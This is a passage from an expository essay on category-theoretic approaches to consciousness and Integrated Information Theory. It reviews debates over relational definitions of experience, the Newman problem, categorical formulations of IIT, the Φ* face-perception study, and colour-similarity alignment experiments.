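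This argument confuses composition in a category, which joins one arrow to the next, with the combining of two experiences into a single moment. It also confuses an identity arrow with the character of an experience. Tsuchiya and Saigo do take context into account, though Bîclea alleges that they ignore it. Their main illustration depends on context, since they treat a grey square on the board and the same square on a blank background as different objects.

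Holism can also cause another problem for composition. Suppose the crayon looks duller next to the sunset than it does next to the wine. The rating for sunset and crayon then concerns one experience of the crayon, and the rating for crayon and wine concerns another. The two comparisons do not share a middle term and cannot be composed, so a high rating between sunset and wine would not count as a violation.

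Experimenters can reduce the problem by keeping the background constant. Bîclea accepts that graded ratings of the same item in different contexts might help to estimate the influence of context, but he argues that subtracting this influence assumes a pure quale underneath, which holists deny. He also considers using whole conscious states as the objects, but thinks this is hardly feasible. Yet the 2016 proposal requires whole states, because IIT identifies a MICS with an entire experience and not with the redness of one crayon. People would then have to compare entire experiences, which differ in many respects at once, and the triangle inequality is most likely to fail in such comparisons.

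### Relations or inner structure

*Understanding Consciousness Through Category Theory* opened the debate in Cognitive Studies. In it, Tsuchiya and Saigo (2019) claimed that the Yoneda lemma allows a rigorous definition of consciousness. Hira (2019), in *Modeling and Definition of Consciousness by Category Theory*, welcomed the attempt to develop new mathematical tools but saw a fundamental difficulty in defining consciousness by mathematical concepts. Yoshihiro Maruyama (2019), in *Category Theory of Consciousness*, called the theory "allegedly categorical" and a case of "fashionable nonsense", a phrase associated with the physicist Alan Sokal's attacks on the misuse of scientific vocabulary.

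Tsuchiya and Saigo (2020) replied in *What does it mean to enrich the definition of consciousness* that they were offering a new viewpoint on what it means to define consciousness, and appealed to enriched categories. By 2021 they no longer offered a definitive definition and only hoped to justify a relational one eventually. Maruyama's charge has some force against the early examples, where the lemma adds nothing to the argument, but less against the enriched version, because people's ratings could contradict it.

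The dispute over definition stems from a disagreement about what makes red the experience it is. Tsuchiya and Saigo propose that the essence of a colour experience lies in its relations to other colours, whereas IIT holds that an experience gets its character from its own internal structure. Hendren and colleagues think the conflict may be only apparent, since they read both approaches as taking experience itself to be an intrinsic structure. But IIT explains the difference between red and blue by the character of each experience, while the relational view explains that character by how each colour differs from the rest.

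The relational view faces the Newman problem, which the mathematician Max Newman first raised against Bertrand Russell's account of what we can know about the physical world. Kleiner explains in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* that a relation, in the usual mathematical sense, is just a list of which things go together, and that one can always write such a list. For example, we can assign the numbers 2, 2 and 4 to the three pairs formed from a toothache, the smell of coffee and the sound of a flute. These experiences then have the same structure as the three reds. So if all we know about a set of experiences is that some relation gives them this structure, we know only that there are three of them.

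In studies of people, researchers can avoid this problem by specifying that the relation they mean is felt dissimilarity, which nobody can assign at will. Kleiner argues that this solution depends on a shared language and is unavailable for non-human systems. The problem therefore remains for Karl and for bats, the cases in which a theory would be most useful.

Kleiner's argument also implies that grounding these relations in inner structure, as Hendren and colleagues propose, leaves the same problem. A Φ-structure, too, is a mathematical structure for which IIT supplies no phenomenal interpretation. Its causal relations depend on how the system works, not on anyone's choice, but IIT does not say which felt relations correspond to them. Introspection can suggest candidates for visual space, such as the inclusion of one region in another. It can't do this for redness because, as Hendren and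 colleagues accept, redness has no parts that introspection can find.

Kleiner's own solution is that a claim about structure requires, besides the list, a felt property that persists through exactly those changes of experience that preserve the relation. If a change from red and orange to blue and turquoise preserves the degree of similarity, the feeling of that degree of similarity must persist too, and it must disappear if the change is to red and blue. An arbitrary list does not guarantee any such feeling. But Kleiner argues that no felt property can meet the condition if a single relation gives every item a unique position, so that the only automorphism leaves everything in place. Kleiner is willing either to look for a better condition or to accept that such relations are not part of the structure of experience. Accepting this would be a problem for the reply to Pautz, which works best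 when every colour has a position that no other colour could occupy.

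## Can IIT's structures be matched with experience in practice?

A functor between experience and IIT's structures requires both to be described as categories. In 2016, Tsuchiya expected the category for IIT to be easier to build than the one for experience. Researchers have since put several parts of IIT into categorical form, but these formulations do not include a functor to experience.

### A category of networks

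Northoff, Tsuchiya and Saigo (2019), in *Mathematics and the Brain*, started from physical networks and left the category of MICSs for later. Each object is a network with a table of transition probabilities, which gives the chance of each next state for every present state. The smaller of their two categories, N0, contains the actual network and its parts. Its arrows are decompositions, which pick out a part, so a network AB has arrows to A, to B and to itself. The larger category, N1, contains all possible networks and also has arrows called disconnections, which lead from a network to a copy that lacks some of its connections.

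Two functors are supposed to run from N0 to N1. The inclusion functor *i* sends each network to itself. The expansion functor *e*, named by Northoff and colleagues, sends each network to its minimally disconnected version, the copy whose missing connections make the least difference. For each network X, a disconnection leads from *i*(X) to *e*(X), and φ measures the difference between the two. If these disconnections are compatible with the arrows between networks, they form a natural transformation from *i* to *e*, which Northoff and colleagues interpret as Φ.

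The natural transformation would relate the cut version of a part to the cut version of the whole in a lawful way. Researchers might then infer the pattern of integrated information in a large system from the patterns in its parts, which Northoff and colleagues call "reverse reductionism". This approach could make IIT easier to apply to systems as large as a brain.

They doubt, however, that the natural transformation exists under IIT 3.0. It requires *e* to be a functor, so the decomposition of ABC into AB must have a counterpart that leads from the cut ABC to the cut AB. A simplified example shows how this can fail. Suppose cuts run in one direction, as in IIT 3.0, and the size of a cut is the total strength of the connections it severs. The connection from B to A has strength 1, and the one from A to B has strength 2. The connections from C to A, C to B and B to C each have strength 5,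 and there is none from A to C.

In AB alone, the minimum cut severs the connection from B to A and has a value of 1. In ABC, any cut that severs this connection also severs a strong one, so the minimum cut instead severs the connection from A to B, with a value of 2. The cut ABC therefore lacks the connection from A to B, which the cut AB still has. Decompositions and disconnections can only remove things, so there is no arrow from the cut ABC to the cut AB, and *e* is not a functor.

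Northoff and colleagues argue that if IIT itself behaves like this, the integrated information of a part can change unpredictably with its surroundings, and they suspect that the postulates would need revision. They also mention preliminary results from neural recordings which suggest that a group of elements plays a similar role in smaller and larger systems. Such a rough regularity could still help with estimates. But N0 and N1 both consist of networks, so a natural transformation between these functors would not connect networks to experience.

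### From physical systems to experiences

Kleiner and Tull, in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* (2021), define IIT as a map from physical systems to experience spaces. An experience space is a set of possible experiences, each with an intensity, together with a distance between any two experiences and a way to rescale an experience to a different intensity. IIT also assigns each state of a system to one experience in that system's space. The definition covers IIT 3.0 and a quantum version of the theory. But it doesn't specify arrows between systems or between experience spaces, so the map is not a functor.

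Even with arrows added, IIT 3.0 may not give each system a single result, because its calculation depends on maxima and minima that may not be unique. If two candidate causes of a mechanism tie for the highest φ, the algorithm does not determine which of them belongs in the concept. Kleiner and Tull point out that such choices can greatly change the result, including Φ.

Tsuchiya, Taguchi and Saigo suggest that universal properties might help. A universal property picks out an object by requiring exactly one suitable arrow between it and every competitor. In a finite set of numbers ordered by ≤, for example, the largest number is the one to which every number has an arrow. A universal property would not by itself break a tie in φ. If we order candidate causes by φ, two that share the highest value both satisfy the property and count as isomorphic, even if they involve different elements.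 Breaking the tie would require arrows that carry more information than the ranking by φ.

Kleiner and Tull also propose that the distances in an experience space should ultimately reflect how similar the experiences feel. This would give the distances a clear meaning, but the two sides of the comparison would no longer be independent of each other, and a test of IIT requires them to be.

A companion paper, *Integrated Information in Process Theories* (Tull and Kleiner, 2020), does use a category. Its objects are physical state spaces and its arrows are processes, which can run one after another or side by side. A system's development over time is an arrow, and so are the processes that yield its cause and effect repertoires. With classical probabilistic processes, the construction essentially gives IIT 3.0, and with quantum processes it gives a version of quantum IIT. The category describes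 the physics that goes into IIT's calculation, but the calculation as a whole is still not a functor. Tull and Kleiner name a functor from systems to spaces of experience as a goal for future work, and expect this to require changes to IIT.

### The axioms as universal properties

Phillips and Tsuchiya (2024), in *Towards a (meta-)mathematical theory of consciousness*, apply universal properties to IIT's axioms. They begin with the experience of the night sky as an extended canvas made of regions, or "spots". If the arrows are inclusions, the overlap of two spots has a universal property because it lies inside both and contains every other spot that does. The union of two spots has the same property with the arrows reversed. These constructions correspond to the composition axiom, which holds that an experience consists of parts and relations.

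Phillips and Tsuchiya move to presheaves to separate the other axioms from composition. A presheaf attaches data to each region of a space and specifies how the data for a larger region restrict to the smaller regions inside it. Their example, from the sailors' adage about red skies, is a sky that is red in the west and black in the east in the evening, while the reverse is true in the morning. A table of these observations has a column for each region and a row for each time. Composition concerns how a row divides into columns. Integration corresponds to the rows forming a single set, and exclusion to that set leaving out other possible rows, such as one in which both regions are red.

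This gives the axioms a common mathematical vocabulary, but the correspondence is loose. For example, the rows of a railway timetable also form a single set that leaves out other possible rows. Phillips and Tsuchiya acknowledge that not every topological space corresponds to an experience, and that IIT's postulates, which they mostly set aside, are needed to identify those that do. Their account therefore gives no way to calculate a brain's Φ-structure and compare it with the person's experience.

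### Seen and unseen faces

An experiment can look for a rougher correspondence without a complete category on either side. *Conscious Perception as Integrated Information Patterns in Human Electrocorticography* (Haun, Oizumi and colleagues, 2017) analysed recordings from six neurosurgical patients with electrodes on the surface of the temporal lobe. The main task used continuous flash suppression, in which one eye sees a face while the other sees rapidly changing coloured patterns that often keep the face out of awareness. Patients chose which of two intervals contained the face and rated its visibility from 1 to 4. Haun and colleagues counted the face as seen if it was rated 3 or 4, and as unseen if it was rated 1 or 2.

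In a second task, a face appeared for about 13 milliseconds in one of four positions before a noise mask followed. A trial counted as seen if the patient identified both the position and the emotional expression. A patient who guessed would get both right about once in twelve trials. A third task showed faces, houses, tools and patterns for half a second without a mask. Across the different tasks and electrode locations, the six patients provided 22 conditions.

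Haun and colleagues could not calculate IIT's Φ from these recordings, so they used an approximation called Φ*. They first estimated *I*, the information that the present state of a group of channels carries about its state a few milliseconds earlier. They then estimated *I**, the information that remains if one treats the parts of the group as independent, using the division that loses least after an adjustment for the size of the parts. The difference is

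Φ* = *I* − *I**.

Each set of four channels has 11 subsets with at least two members, so it yields a pattern of 11 values. For comparison, Haun and colleagues calculated the same patterns with *I* alone and with entropy, a measure of how varied the activity is.

In one patient's right fusiform gyrus, a region associated with seeing faces, the Φ*-patterns for seen faces clearly resembled one another across all three tasks and differed from those for unseen faces. Over all conditions, Φ*-patterns classified percepts better than either alternative. The type of pattern had a significant effect (F(2, 425) = 15.3, p < 0.001), and Φ* differed significantly from each of the others (p < 0.001). Φ*-patterns also did better in the three patients with enough trials to analyze faces at a single contrast, where the physical stimulus was the same and only its visibility varied.

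Most sets of four channels classified percepts at chance level, so the effect was local. The main analysis used the sets in which Φ* rose most after a stimulus, which could have favoured Φ*. Haun and colleagues repeated the analysis with sets chosen by *I* or entropy, and Φ* still did best, though overall accuracy tended to be lower. They note that Φ* may perform well because each step of its calculation removes noise. If so, Φ* could be a good marker of what people see without being identical to the experience.

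Grouping brain patterns by percept also falls well short of constructing a functor. The study sorted trials into categories such as "visible face" and "visible pattern" but did not measure how similar the patients' experiences were, so there was no detailed structure of experience for the map to preserve. For instance, the study could not test whether faces that looked more alike produced closer Φ*-patterns. Each channel also combined the activity of tens of thousands of neurons, and the analysis did not identify the complex responsible, according to IIT, for the whole experience. Haun and colleagues accordingly describe the study as limited and indirect, not as a direct test of IIT.

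### Matching colours without their names

Research on colour has supplied the detailed similarity data that the study of faces lacked. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) compared structures of similarity judgements for 93 colours, which form 4,278 different pairs. They asked whether these similarities alone could match one structure with another, without assuming that red corresponds to red.

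They used Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which searches for the matching that makes the dissimilarities in two structures agree best. Suppose two people both give the sunset and the crayon a dissimilarity of 2, the crayon and the wine 2, and the sunset and the wine 4. If we match each red with its namesake, all three numbers agree and the error is 0. If we match each person's sunset with the other's crayon, two of the three numbers are off by 2, so the squared errors add up to 8. Swapping the sunset with the wine instead also gives an error of 0, so the method cannot distinguish that matching from the first. A larger and less regular structure can remove such ties. The full method can also divide a colour's weight among several partners.

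Researchers use the colour labels only afterwards, to count how many colours the method matched correctly. Kawakita and colleagues found that the 93-colour structures of colour-neurotypical people could be aligned in this way. In an earlier workshop version, also titled *Is My "red" Your "red"?*, Kawakita et al. reported that the structures of colour-blind people could not be aligned with those of colour-neurotypical people. They inferred that, in structural terms, one colour-neurotypical person's red is the same as another's but differs from a colour-blind person's.

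*Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, a related paper that also used 93 colours, shows that the method does not always succeed. When it compared people's judgements with LAB, a standard model of colour space, it correctly matched only four colours (4.30%), whereas chance would match one (1.08%). It did better with similarities from the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which fits Allen's observation about such models.

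This test is stricter than asking for a functor. A functor between enriched categories of dissimilarities is a map that never increases a dissimilarity, so it could send every colour to the same point. Optimal transport penalises decreases as well as increases. But Kawakita and colleagues compared one set of judgements about experience with another. A test of IIT's claim that experiences are identical to Φ-structures would have to replace one of those sets with distances between Φ-structures.

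### Information structures and reports

Nobody can yet fill in that table. The number of possible relations grows too fast for a full calculation from neural data, and Hendren and colleagues acknowledge that IIT 4.0 has no ready-made measure of the distance between two Φ-structures. The earth mover's distance previously served this purpose, but the intrinsic difference does not automatically do so. They mention work in preparation that extends optimal transport to structures that, like Φ-structures, have relations among more than two items.

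Researchers can meanwhile compute information structures from neural data and use them as stand-ins for Φ-structures. The Φ*-patterns of 2017 are an early example. Hendren and colleagues compare them to the Perturbational Complexity Index, which measures the brain's response to stimulation and serves as a practical proxy for the level of consciousness. An information structure would be a proxy for the contents of experience. If it didn't match people's judgements of colour similarity, though, the approximation could be wrong rather than IIT.

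Researchers know about people's experiences mainly through reports, which leave things out. Tsuchiya, Saigo and Phillips (2023), in *An adjunction hypothesis between qualia and reports*, model the relation between experiences and reports with a pair of functors. Respond sends an experience to a report, and Infer sends a report back to an experience. Applying Respond and then Infer need not return the original experience, but the deviation must follow a rule.

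For preorders, the functors Respond and Infer form an adjunction if, for every experience *x* and report *y*, Respond(*x*) ≤ *y* exactly when *x* ≤ Infer(*y*). Suppose someone sees eleven shades, numbered from 0 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), and calls shades 0 to 2 white, 3 to 7 grey and 8 to 10 black. Let ≤ mean "not darker than". Shade 7 is the darkest shade whose report is not darker than "grey", so Infer must send "grey" to shade 7. Shade 5 then becomes "grey" and returns as shade 7. There is an arrow from 5 to 7 but none from 7 to 5, so the round trip does not give an equivalence.

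Tsuchiya and colleagues suggest that Infer could choose the most representative colour for each label. That works for black if the most typical black is also the darkest shade. It does not work for grey if the typical grey is shade 5, because shade 6 would come back as the lighter shade 5, which the adjunction forbids. The reverse adjunction, with Infer and Respond exchanged, would require the lightest grey, shade 3. The hypothesis therefore requires not only that reports be imperfect but informative, but also that any errors in the inferences from them be in the same direction.

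Tsuchiya and colleagues argue that experiences and reports can form equivalent categories when the arrows mean "indistinguishably similar". This requires all the shades that share a label to be indistinguishable, but a person can usually tell apart some of the shades they call red.

Tsuchiya, Taguchi and Saigo also propose reconstruction experiments. One group would briefly view arrays of pictures and describe what they saw. A second group would use the descriptions to choose the experience that fits best. In a version with letters, the original viewer would score how well someone else had reconstructed the experience. This could reveal systematic losses in communication, but the viewer's score is itself a report from memory, so it would not give researchers direct access to the original experience.

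### The proposed colour test

Hendren and colleagues outline how a more direct test might work. IIT's proponents conjecture that tightly connected groups of colour-selective neurons, perhaps in early visual cortex, give rise to "colour kernels". Each colour would correspond to one kernel, which is part of the larger Φ-structure. People cannot divide redness into parts by introspection, so nobody knows what internal structure these kernels should have.

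Researchers would first identify the relevant groups of neurons and calculate kernels from them, or from simplified models of them. They would then align the kernels with one another and check whether the results reproduce the similarities that people report. For example, the kernel for red should be closer to the one for orange than to the one for blue. Hendren and colleagues describe this as a commutative diagram, in which two routes lead to the same result. One route goes from a pair of hues to people's judgement of their similarity, and the other goes through the hues' kernels to a measure of how alike the kernels are.

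There may be several ways to align the same kernels, for example by brightness or saturation instead of hue. Hendren and colleagues propose using people's judgements to find the pattern of causes and effects within the kernels that recovers the similarities among hues. This could help IIT's proponents discover what a colour kernel is, but it would not be an independent test, because the pattern would be chosen to match the judgements. To test it independently, researchers could fix the pattern using some hues and then predict the similarities among others, or apply it to the brains of colour-blind people and predict how their judgements differ.

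Hendren and colleagues also make the stronger prediction that, if the identity holds, a fully calculated kernel should already specify hue, saturation and brightness. It should also explain, without relying on people's judgements, why red feels closer to orange than to blue.
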